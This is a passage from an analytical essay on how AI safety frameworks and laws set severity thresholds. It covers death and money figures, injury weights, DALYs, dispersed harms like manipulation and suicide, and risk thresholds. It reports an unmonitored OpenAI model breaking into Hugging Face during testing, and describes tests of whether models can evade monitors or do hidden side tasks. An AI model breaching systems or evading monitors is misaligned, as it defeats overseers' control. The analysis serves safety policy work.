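There are decent reasons to set a higher threshold for financial losses. Insurers and governments can compensate people for lost property but not for lost lives, billion-dollar losses happen every year, and estimates of financial damage are much less reliable than counts of the dead. I'd therefore accept a money figure two or three times the official value. OpenAI's is roughly seven times that value, which needs an explanation that OpenAI hasn't published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules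 after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking, the risk that the high money figure affects most. The revision may give OpenAI a chance to explain the figure.

### An attack that crosses neither figure

Suppose a model acting without supervision attacks a region's hospitals and power supply. Forty patients die, and the destroyed equipment costs $900 million. The attack falls below both of SB 53's thresholds, so it wouldn't count as catastrophic under that law.

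At the rate the law implies, the 40 deaths equal $800 million, and the combined harm is $1.7 billion. Using the official transport value, the total is about $1.47 billion. Each death would have to be valued at only $2.5 million for the total to fall to $1 billion. Yet an attack that killed 51 people and caused no property damage would meet the law's threshold, with a combined harm of $1.02 billion at the law's rate.

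Any "or" rule, under which an event qualifies by reaching at least one of several thresholds, can miss an event that falls just short of each. With two thresholds, such an event can do almost twice the qualifying amount of harm. With three, such as the Future of Life Institute's separate thresholds for deaths, injuries and property, it can do almost three times that amount.

The alternative is to add the harms together. A drafter could express each harm as a fraction of its own figure and count any event whose fractions add up to 1 or more:

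deaths ÷ 50 + losses ÷ $1 billion ≥ 1

The hospital attack scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and qualifies. This rule covers everything the "or" rule covers, because an event that reaches either figure scores at least 1. It also covers mixed events such as 25 deaths with $500 million of damage. To fix the gap without covering many more events, a drafter would have to raise the required total, perhaps to 1.3, but then 51 deaths with no damage would no longer qualify.

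Officials already use a calculation like this for road accidents. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) explains the version used by the US agency that regulates trucks and buses. The agency values each death at the full official figure and each injury at a fraction of it, then adds medical bills, lost productivity, legal costs, property damage and the cost of the traffic delay. The average fatal crash comes to about $15.2 million in 2023 dollars, compared with roughly $331,000 for a crash with injuries and $49,000 for one where nobody is hurt.

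FMCSA uses these totals to judge the benefits of proposed regulations. Those benefits are summed over thousands of crashes, so errors about individual crashes tend to cancel out. An AI severity threshold has to classify a single event, often one that hasn't happened yet, so one error could change the classification. In the hospital case, the company would only have to argue that the losses were below $200 million for the attack to fall below the threshold. Adding harms together also risks counting some of them twice. Workers presumably consider their future earnings when they decide how much danger to accept, so the value of a statistical life already includes some of the income that a victim's family loses.

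Another option is to set a separate threshold for each harm. Crossing the one for deaths might require safeguards against weapons, for example, while crossing the one for money might require safeguards against hacking. Nobody then has to put a price on a life. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators moved away from this approach for rocket launches, mainly to simplify licensing. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total barely changed, but an operator with a high debris risk and no toxic fuel could now pass.

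Separate thresholds suit a company whose biology and security teams work independently. But the hospital attack still meets none of them, and it isn't obvious which team would be responsible for it.

The "or" rule is probably the best of these for a law, because a court can apply it without an argument about the value of life. A company deciding which risks to cover doesn't have that reason to rely on the rule alone. It can keep the "or" rule as its published threshold and also add up the harms for any scenario that comes close to either figure. Similarly, the US Department of Transportation requires its analysts to report deaths and injuries both separately and in total.

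### What counts as a dollar of damage

All of these rules need a figure for financial loss, but people can get very different figures for the same event. A cyberattack on a port might ruin $200 million of cranes and computers, cost the port $600 million in fees while it is closed, and cost factories waiting for parts $1.5 billion in production. The damage is $200 million, $800 million or $2.3 billion, depending on which of these losses are counted. California's "damage to, or loss of, property" clearly covers the cranes and computers and may cover nothing else. OpenAI's "economic damage" could cover all three losses, although some of the factories will make up their lost production later, and only the part they never recover is a loss.

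Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only first-order effects, meaning harm directly from developing, deploying or using the AI system. They admit that the line can be blurry. For example, the port's lost fees look direct and the factories' losses don't, but a factory owner might disagree. FMCSA counts losses beyond the vehicles in a crash, including the time other drivers lose in the resulting traffic. A threshold can use either approach if it states which one.

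Theft raises a different problem because it moves wealth rather than destroying it. If a model steals $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency, the owners lose $1.2 billion, but somebody else now has the coins, which economists call a transfer. The loss to society as a whole is smaller, and consists mostly of the investigation, extra security and lost trust. If malware instead wrecks $1.2 billion of machinery, that wealth is gone. SB 53 treats the two cases alike, since its list of conduct includes theft and stolen property is lost to its owner. That makes sense in a law that protects victims, but much less in a sum that adds deaths to dollars, where the theft would count as much as 60 deaths at California's rate.

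Estimates of cyber losses are also very uncertain, even when people agree on what to include. In May 2017, attackers used the WannaCry malware to lock files on computers around the world and demand payment. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, put the potential cost at $4 billion. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group, expected losses in the hundreds of millions and no more than $1 billion. With a threshold of $1 billion, whether WannaCry counted would depend on which estimate was used. Most victims of such attacks never publish their losses, so later research can't settle which estimate was closer. A threshold should at least specify the kind of estimate it relies on, such as insured losses or losses that companies report in their accounts.

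Inflation gradually changes the exchange rate between deaths and money, as well as the real value of the money figure. The official value of a statistical life has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year, because the department adjusts it for prices and incomes. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach $20 million around 2035, and the official value of fifty deaths will equal California's money figure of $1 billion. After that, the money figure will be easier to reach than the death figure. A drafter can avoid this by tying the money figure to a published index.

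The most serious problem with measuring harm in money is that it undercounts harm to poor people. If an attack on a dam destroys 100,000 homes worth $5,000 each, the loss is $500 million, half of California's threshold. If it destroys 100,000 American homes worth $300,000 each, the loss is $30 billion. The families in the first case may well be worse off, since they are less likely to have savings or insurance.

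Valuing deaths in money can give less weight to deaths in poorer countries. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2021) explains that these values depend on what people would pay for safety given their budgets, and people with less money can pay less. If the value of a life is proportional to income, as the transport formula assumes, it would be $1.42 million in a country where people earn a tenth as much as Americans. An attack there would have to kill 500 people to count for as much as one that killed 50 in the United States.

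Few people would defend that result in a safety framework for a product used worldwide. The US Department of Transportation avoids the same problem at home by using one value for everybody, whatever their income or age, and a developer can do the same worldwide. Lost homes and livelihoods are harder to value this way, because there is no single price for a house. A developer could instead measure the damage against the size of the local economy, or count the people who lose their homes. A count of deaths doesn't depend on local incomes or prices, which is a good reason never to rely on a money figure alone.

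### How much an injury should count

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". In the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the reporting rules for stolen or runaway models refer to "bodily injury" and the 24-hour rule refers to "serious physical injury", but the act doesn't define those terms either.

A court interpreting SB 53 might look at California's Penal Code, where "serious bodily injury" includes a broken bone, a concussion or a loss of consciousness. The federal criminal definition is much stricter, requiring something like a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or a lasting loss of function. Under California's definition, a train derailment in which 51 people each broke a wrist would reach SB 53's casualty figure. OpenAI's undefined "grave injury" sounds closer to the federal definition.

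The law also counts each serious injury as one death. The US Department of Transportation values injuries much lower, as fractions of a death based on how much quality of life a typical victim loses:

| Injury level | Fraction of a death | Injuries equal to 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 16,667 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 1,064 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 476 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 188 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 84 |

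On these weights, 51 serious injuries are about as bad as 5.4 deaths, or $76 million at the official rate. They reach California's threshold, but an attack that kills exactly 50 people, equivalent to $710 million, doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's figures of 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries imply that a serious injury is 0.2 times as bad as a death, which is between the department's weights for serious and severe injuries.

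Weighting injuries would also change how some past attacks count. The Tokyo sarin attack exceeds California's threshold because the law counts each of its 54 critical and severe cases the same as a death. If the hospitals' categories matched the department's, which they only roughly do, the 14 deaths and 54 weighted injuries would be equivalent to about 34 deaths.

There is still a case for counting a serious injury the same as a death. Whether a victim dies or survives with serious injuries often depends on luck and on how quickly an ambulance arrives, which are unrelated to how dangerous the model was. A developer also can't predict the split between deaths and serious injuries with much confidence, so counting both equally avoids false precision. But this argument only works for injuries that could easily have been fatal, so it supports a strict definition of "serious" that excludes injuries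 such as a broken wrist.

### Counting lost years of healthy life

The department's injury levels come from a scale for physical accidents, and they fit car crashes better than infections or poisoning. Health economists have a measure that covers all of these, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total for an event has two parts:

DALYs = deaths × years of life each victim lost + survivors × disability weight × years with the disability

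The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of these weights, gives blindness about 0.19. The attack that killed 20 people and blinded 200 counted under California's wording but not under OpenAI's 2026 sentence. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and those blinded still do, the deaths account for 20 × 40 = 800 DALYs and the injuries for 200 × 0.19 × 40 = 1,520. The total is 2,320 DALYs, equivalent to 58 deaths at 40 years each.

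That is slightly above a threshold of 50 deaths. The same attack counts as 220 casualties under California's rule and as 20 under a rule that ignores injuries. DALYs also account for how long an illness lasts. If 100,000 people have a moderate infection with a disability weight of 0.05 for two weeks and all recover, together they lose about 190 DALYs, equivalent to about five deaths.

The weights are open to dispute. Earlier editions of the same study gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, which would raise the attack's total to 5,600 DALYs, or 140 deaths. The weight later fell mainly because researchers changed how they asked people to compare health problems.

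DALYs also make the victims' ages matter. The deaths of 50 people who would each have lived another 10 years count as 500 DALYs, while the deaths of 50 children with 75 years ahead of them count as 3,750. Many people think a child's death is worse, but regulators have been wary of building that into their figures. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, has returned to a single value for all ages, according to a February 2026 notice in the Federal Register. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote or co-wrote most of the wage studies behind the transport figure, had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its earlier approach.

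A developer who wants to count injuries without weighting deaths by age can assign every death the same number of lost years, such as 40, and use the disability weights only for survivors. A threshold of 50 deaths then becomes 2,000 DALYs, whatever the victims' ages.

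## Harms that a death toll or damage figure misses

A count of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) can cover blindness and long illness as well as death, but a developer has little reason to do one for a harm that its framework leaves out. OpenAI has five criteria for including a harm and Meta has four, and severity is only one of them. Both companies require a harm to meet every criterion, so they exclude a harm that fails any one of them, however many people it could kill.

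### What the inclusion criteria remove

OpenAI uses its criteria to choose its "Tracked Categories", the capabilities it tests for before each major release. Meta's criteria are almost the same, and OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts a harm as plausible only if its staff can define a scenario to simulate. The nuclear weapons example in the table comes from OpenAI's framework, and the other examples are illustrations.

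| Criterion | What a harm needs in order to pass | A harm it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the model to the harm | A general decline in people's judgement |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Nuclear weapons |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | A scenario that reaches the company's bar | A biased hiring tool |
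| Net new | An outcome people can't already achieve at that scale, at that cost or with those skills | A rumour that a newspaper could spread as easily |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Damage that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | A slow loss of trust in public institutions |

There is a good case for filtering. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the April 2025 version, gives the aim as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Testing before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm. Updating a model won't recall a contagious pathogen, but a company can replace a model that flatters people too much, as OpenAI did that same month when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of launch. Filtering for measurable risks also makes sense, because a company that promises to hold back a model at a certain threshold must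 be able to tell when the model has reached it.

Measurability and speed concern how easily a company can manage a harm rather than how bad it is. In the same update, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its Tracked Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Under these criteria, OpenAI removed a risk that easily meets its own definition of severe harm, since a nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more than the thousands of people in that definition.

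OpenAI made nuclear weapons a "Research Category". It works on threat models and better tests, and still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but the category has no capability threshold that would by itself hold up a release. Meta also leaves nuclear weapons out for now, on the grounds that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting the nuclear material, which a chatbot can't supply. This is a better reason than OpenAI's lack of a good test, because it is an argument that the risk is low, whereas the lack of a test leaves the size of the risk unknown.

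The "net new" criterion probably excludes fewer harms than it seems to. Under both companies' wording, fraud counts as new if AI lets people commit it at a tenth of the cost, and AI makes many things cheaper. OpenAI compares outcomes with what people could do using the tools of 2021, so a harm still counts as new even if several AI companies have made it possible since then.

Companies also have some freedom in how they apply the criteria. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it describes it as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences. That is sensible, but another company could have cited the same difficulties as a reason to leave self-improvement out. According to Fortune (2025), the update split AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories.

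The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 may change these criteria. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing thresholds.

### One death per million users

Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms won't meet all its criteria because they happen gradually or people can partly repair them. The clearest case is a small harm to each of a very large number of users.

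Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each year it contributes to one death per million users that wouldn't otherwise have happened:

1,000,000,000 users × 1 death per 1,000,000 users = 1,000 deaths a year

If a chatbot caused 1,000 separate deaths a year, the annual toll would be 20 times California's figure of 50. It still wouldn't be a catastrophe under California's law, which requires the deaths to come from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such rule, and the total would reach "thousands" within two or three years, so the harm could count as severe there. It would more likely fail the framework's tests of speed and remedy. Each death is permanent, but if someone noticed the first few, the company could change the chatbot and prevent most of the rest.

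In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that December that the potential effect of models on mental health was something "we saw a preview of in 2025".

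None of this shows how many people chatbots have harmed. Altman's remark is a chief executive's impression rather than a measurement, and the estimates count users in distress, whatever the cause. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who do. Someone who is becoming delusional may also talk to a chatbot more because of the delusion.

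Individual cases are also limited as evidence of how much harm a model causes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Chat logs that show a model responding terribly are reason enough to fix it, but they can't show what the person would have done without it, and a handful of lawsuits isn't enough to calculate a rate per million.

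No trial could be large enough to show whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate by about 1%. About 90 people per million die by suicide each year worldwide. To detect a rise to 91 with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), researchers would need about 1.4 billion people with the chatbot and another 1.4 billion without it, for a year. National statistics wouldn't reveal a rise that small either, since the American suicide rate went up by about 4% between 2020 and 2021 alone. A chatbot could cause 1,000 deaths a year without anyone being able to show it from death statistics.

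The product could also prevent deaths. If it talked three people out of suicide for each of the 1,000 deaths it caused a year, there would be 2,000 fewer deaths a year overall. The developer could then correctly say that its product saves lives, but the 1,000 deaths would still need investigating. Hospitals investigate surgical errors even though surgery saves far more people than it kills. A framework that covers this kind of harm should state whether it counts deaths before or after subtracting the lives saved, because that choice can determine whether a product appears to increase or reduce deaths.

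A framework can cover harm that is spread across many victims. Meta lists large-scale scams as catastrophic, although the losses build up one victim at a time and banks can sometimes return the money. Fraud presumably meets the "net new" criterion because Meta's scenario requires the scams to take much less money or time than they would without frontier AI. It's harder to see how fraud meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, and Meta doesn't explain.

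Meta tests for fraud risk without counting victims. Its staff and outside experts identify the steps that most limit criminals today, then test whether a model removes those limits. Two such steps are running tens of thousands of realistic social media and bank accounts at once and getting stolen money past anti-money-laundering checks. This works because fraud is a business with bottlenecks. Chatbot-related suicide involves no criminal or bottleneck, so a developer would need a different test for it.

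### Manipulation and harm to democracy

Suppose 30 million people vote in an election that one candidate would win by 50,000 votes. If a campaign used a model to persuade one voter in a thousand to switch from that candidate to the runner-up, 30,000 votes would move, shifting the margin by 60,000 and changing the winner. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so the harm is zero on every scale in the previous two sections. Severity can't be measured by who won, because the country would be split roughly in half over whether the result was a harm.

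OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in its first framework. It dropped the category in April 2025, citing its definition of severe harm and saying that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. The company said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations (covert campaigns to shape public opinion).

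The argument about society has some force, because a company can't repair a country's news media by delaying a model. But it also applies to several risks that OpenAI does track, since preparing for a pandemic is mostly a job for governments. The argument from the definition is stronger but circular, because a definition that counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage will exclude harm to democracy, whatever its size.

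Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it was adding a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, based on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. In the current version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

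Researchers can measure the first half of that threshold, the change in people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to chatbots about political issues and recorded how far their views moved. It is harder to link changed views to severe harm. A change of four points on a 100-point scale might fade within weeks or might decide an election, depending on who changed their minds and when.

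Google agrees that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other risks and that society can defend itself. But it uses those facts to decide how strong the safeguards should be, while OpenAI and Meta use them to decide whether a risk belongs in the framework. Google cites the harm's "lower velocity" as a reason not to require very costly protection against model theft. This approach is better because a slow harm gets weaker safeguards instead of none. In practice, however, Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds.

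The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole as well as on health and public security. The code of practice written under the act requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. It also treats speed and irreversibility as features that can make a risk more serious, though neither is required.

OpenAI had to bring manipulation back for its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists influence operations, election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes as a systemic risk. The document has tables that sort models into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For manipulation, it has only a paragraph that describes "this risk tier" as exploratory, without defining a tier. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is still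 developing an approach for manipulation.

The company prefers to monitor for manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand. A decent argument for this is that tests of single conversations would miss an influence operation made up of 10,000 posts that are each harmless, because the pattern is visible only to someone who sees all the accounts together. But monitoring only covers people who use the model through the company's own service, and it may find an operation only after the election it targeted. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign. Few courts would do that, and a country can't easily rerun an election months later.

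### Loss of control and automated AI research

The harm from loss of control is hard to measure in advance because it lies several steps in the future and could take almost any form. A model that escapes its developer's control might do little, steal money or help start a war. For this risk, developers have therefore replaced the harm count with an event or ability that they can observe before any harm occurs.

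Meta chose as its markers two failures that many different routes to disaster have in common: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta tests for them in stages. At an early checkpoint, evaluators test whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task worse. Leading models can now do much longer software tasks, so this checkpoint mostly serves to move them on to harder tests, such as whether a model can recognise a monitoring system and bypass it undetected.

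Meta also gives example thresholds for release, including a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used. Like xAI's limits, this threshold is unrelated to how many people a dishonest model might harm.

Anthropic's marker for automated AI research has the most exact definition. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, the normal yearly gain is 3× from more computing power and 3× from better methods, or 9× in total. Yearly gains multiply, so a doubled rate means 9 × 9 = 81× in a single year.

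The threshold is measured against the fastest pace that AI companies kept up over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified a case that had caused confusion, in which progress would have slowed from 9× to 3× a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9×. AI has then doubled the speed of research, since a year's progress would otherwise take two years (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

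OpenAI set its critical threshold for self-improvement much higher. One of its tests is whether the company can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. In three months the company would produce about three generations, which would have taken more than a year in 2024. If it relied on this test alone, it would confirm the danger after most of the acceleration had happened. OpenAI also gives an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't explain how to recognise one.

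Google has a similar threshold with no number, "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google points out that it can learn a lot about this risk from its own progress, because outsiders are unlikely to work harder than Google at using its models for AI research. With weapons, an outsider might work harder than the company's own testers to get dangerous help from a model.

### Whether the markers track severity

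These markers mostly don't track severity, since they aren't reached more often, or by a wider margin, when the likely harm is greater. Two companies could reach Anthropic's doubled rate of progress in the same month and get the same reading, even if the resulting harm was very different. One might keep its models well guarded and use the extra progress to make them cheaper, while the other might lose a model to thieves who use it to design weapons.

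Markers can also fail to cover the cases they are meant to identify. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Meta's scenarios for losing the ability to monitor a model involve an AI that disables or evades its monitors. They don't cover a monitor that nobody switched on, although the model goes unmonitored in that case too.

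The breach suggests a simpler marker, the share of a model's activity that anyone monitors. OpenAI has since required monitoring of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system checks every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost.

So these markers are better understood as capability thresholds, or as signs that a company's defences are weakening, than as measures of harm. They can still be useful if they come early enough to act on and don't constantly give false alarms. A developer that waited for the first 50 deaths from a runaway model would have waited too long. Companies also take the uncounted risks seriously. Google, for example, recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach its AI research thresholds than for those that reach its weapons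 thresholds.

The markers lack a stated link to severity. Meta comes closest by stating its assumption that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. Readers can at least dispute an assumption that is written down. Framework writers who use a marker should state how large a harm it is meant to precede, how it would lead to that harm, and what evidence would show that the marker was set in the wrong place.

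### Options for a framework writer

A written scenario works well as a threshold for harms that people can recognise but can't count. Two readers would probably agree on whether "a national court or electoral authority annuls a result because of a campaign in which our model played a material part" has happened, whereas "harm to democracy" is too vague to apply. But a scenario covers only what its writer thought of. A campaign that swung an election and was never discovered would cause as much harm without matching this scenario, so the writer needs several scenarios and should revise them after each real case.

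Proxy measures suit harms that a developer can test for in advance. To test how a model responds to distressed users, a developer can have clinicians write difficult conversations and judge the model's replies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of its hardest test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company could require a minimum score before release. But nobody knows how many deaths the improvement from 77% to 91% would prevent, and a company that trains a model to score well on a test may improve the score more than the model's behaviour.

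The most direct way to make a threshold cover harm spread across many incidents is to replace "in a single incident" with a period such as "in any 12 months". The Future of Life Institute's model bill counts harm over a period in this way. But a total depends on how many people use a system as well as how dangerous it is to each user. A chatbot with a billion users and one extra death per million users would reach 1,000 deaths. A companion app with 2 million users and 50 extra deaths per million would reach only 100, though it is 50 times as dangerous to each user. Covering both cases requires a limit on the rate as well as on the total.

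Cumulative counts also include nearly every widely used product. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, but few would call the car a catastrophe in the sense that these frameworks intend. Deaths can be counted only after release, so a cumulative count is a poor test for whether to launch a new model. It works better as a trigger for changing or withdrawing an existing one. Because death statistics show so little, the count would have to rest on reviews of individual cases, and the framework should state what evidence is enough to include a death.

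The remaining option is to keep such harms out of the catastrophic-risk framework and handle them through a separate process, as Meta does with gradual harms and OpenAI does with persuasion. A separate process suits mental health harms because assessing them requires clinicians more than weapons experts, and most of the evidence comes from people using the product. OpenAI publishes work of this kind separately, and its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026.

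A separate process is probably the best place to handle most dispersed harms, but moving a harm there can amount to dropping it without saying so, because the company's commitment to hold a model back no longer covers it. The framework's writer can restore that commitment by giving the separate process its own threshold, such as a minimum score on the clinicians' test or a maximum rate of confirmed cases, and by naming someone with the authority to delay a launch when a model fails to meet it.

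## Using a severity threshold in a deployment decision

Someone with the authority to delay a launch still needs a rule for when to do so, and a severity threshold isn't enough because it leaves out probability. Suppose a developer's threshold is 1,000 deaths, and its experts agree that an attack carried out with a new model's help could kill 5,000 people. The developer would never release a capable model if it withheld every one that could conceivably play a part in such an attack, and it would release them all if it withheld only those certain to cause one. It also needs to estimate how likely the attack is and set a risk threshold, which is the highest probability it will accept.

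In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They warn that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also make a threshold too lax, because a path to disaster that looks far-fetched for any one attacker becomes a serious risk if thousands of people try it.

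### From a risk threshold to a safeguard

A company can apply a risk threshold directly, as most other industries do. It estimates the risk of a release and adds any safeguards needed to bring the estimate below the threshold. Alternatively, it can use the risk threshold once, in advance, to work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and at release the staff only have to test whether the model has reached it. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide which general requirements to impose on power plants.

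Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies rely mainly on the indirect method, because tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. A direct estimate can then help check whether the capability threshold was set in the right place. They want the estimate to inform the decision without settling it. For example, if the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This exception is generous, because a company that wants to launch can usually find such a reason.

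*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter scheme that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. It calls the limit a risk tolerance and pairs it with two indicators a company can measure. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, tracks how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as the share of attacks the safeguards stop, tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level.

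Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A company that has chosen its tolerance and measured its model can calculate how strong its safeguards must be. If it can't build safeguards that strong, Campos and colleagues say it must stop development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice a company often has to work with the safeguards it has and limit the model's abilities instead.

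The calculation needs a way to link test scores to real-world events. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts over several rounds, for example about which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. The limit can also use a written scenario instead of a death toll, as long as the scenario has a probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

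### A worked case

A hypothetical developer has a severity threshold of 1,000 deaths. Its advisers think about two groups worldwide seriously attempt a biological attack each year that could kill that many people. Without the developer's model, 0.1% of these attempts succeed, but 0.5% would succeed if the groups had the model without safeguards.

Small improvements can produce a rise of that size. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If a group has a 25% chance of getting through each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 35%, the group's chance of completing all five rises to 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. That makes the attack about five times as likely to succeed, even though the group is still more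 likely to fail than succeed at each stage.

The risk that the model adds is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate:

2 attempts a year × (0.5% − 0.1%) = 0.008 attacks a year

That is one extra attack every 125 years. Suppose the developer's risk threshold for such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.0001. Then only 0.0001 ÷ 0.008, or 1.25%, of the added risk may remain, so the safeguards have to remove the other 98.75%.

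A filter that refuses 98.75% of dangerous requests would not be enough, because attackers can try again. If each request had an independent 1.25% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 72% chance of at least one success. The developer has to measure how often a persistent attacker gets what they need despite the combined effect of filters, account monitoring and bans.

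The limit in this example applies only to the risk the model adds. The two groups already succeed 0.1% of the time, which comes to 0.002 attacks a year, 20 times the limit. A limit on the total risk would forbid releasing even a model that gave attackers no help. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the increase wherever AI worsens an existing danger, and stating it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

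Suppose the developer lowers its severity threshold to 50 deaths, and ten times as many attempts qualify. With unchanged success rates, the same model adds 20 × 0.4% = 0.08 attacks a year. If the limit stays at 1 in 10,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.875% of the added risk. Only 0.125% may remain, a tenth of the share allowed before.

But the developer might reasonably accept a higher probability of an attack that kills 50 people than of one that kills 1,000. If it raised the limit to 1 in 1,000 a year when it lowered the threshold to 50 deaths, the safeguards would again have to stop 98.75%. Whether a threshold of 50 deaths is stricter than one of 1,000 therefore depends on the probability allowed for each. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing companies' thresholds by number of deaths.

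### How often regulators let large accidents happen

Industrial safety regulators have paired death tolls with probabilities for decades. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its best-known criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. Under this criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's threshold uses almost the same number of deaths, but HSE's also specifies a frequency, so an inspector can compare a chemical plant's estimated risk with it. When HSE made rough estimates for about 1,400 hazardous sites, around 50 exceeded the criterion.

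A regulator can't use one point to judge both accidents that kill 10 people and accidents that kill 10,000. Engineers therefore draw an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site's curve should stay below it. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a TU Delft textbook, describes the line by the frequency it allows at N = 1, its slope, and any cut-off beyond which no frequency is acceptable.

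In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, the line passes through the 50-death criterion with a slope of −1. The axes are logarithmic, so this slope means that ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the frequency:

highest tolerable frequency per year = 0.01 ÷ N

The formula gives 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths. A regulator especially averse to large accidents could choose a slope of −2, which would require accidents with ten times the deaths to be a hundredth as frequent.

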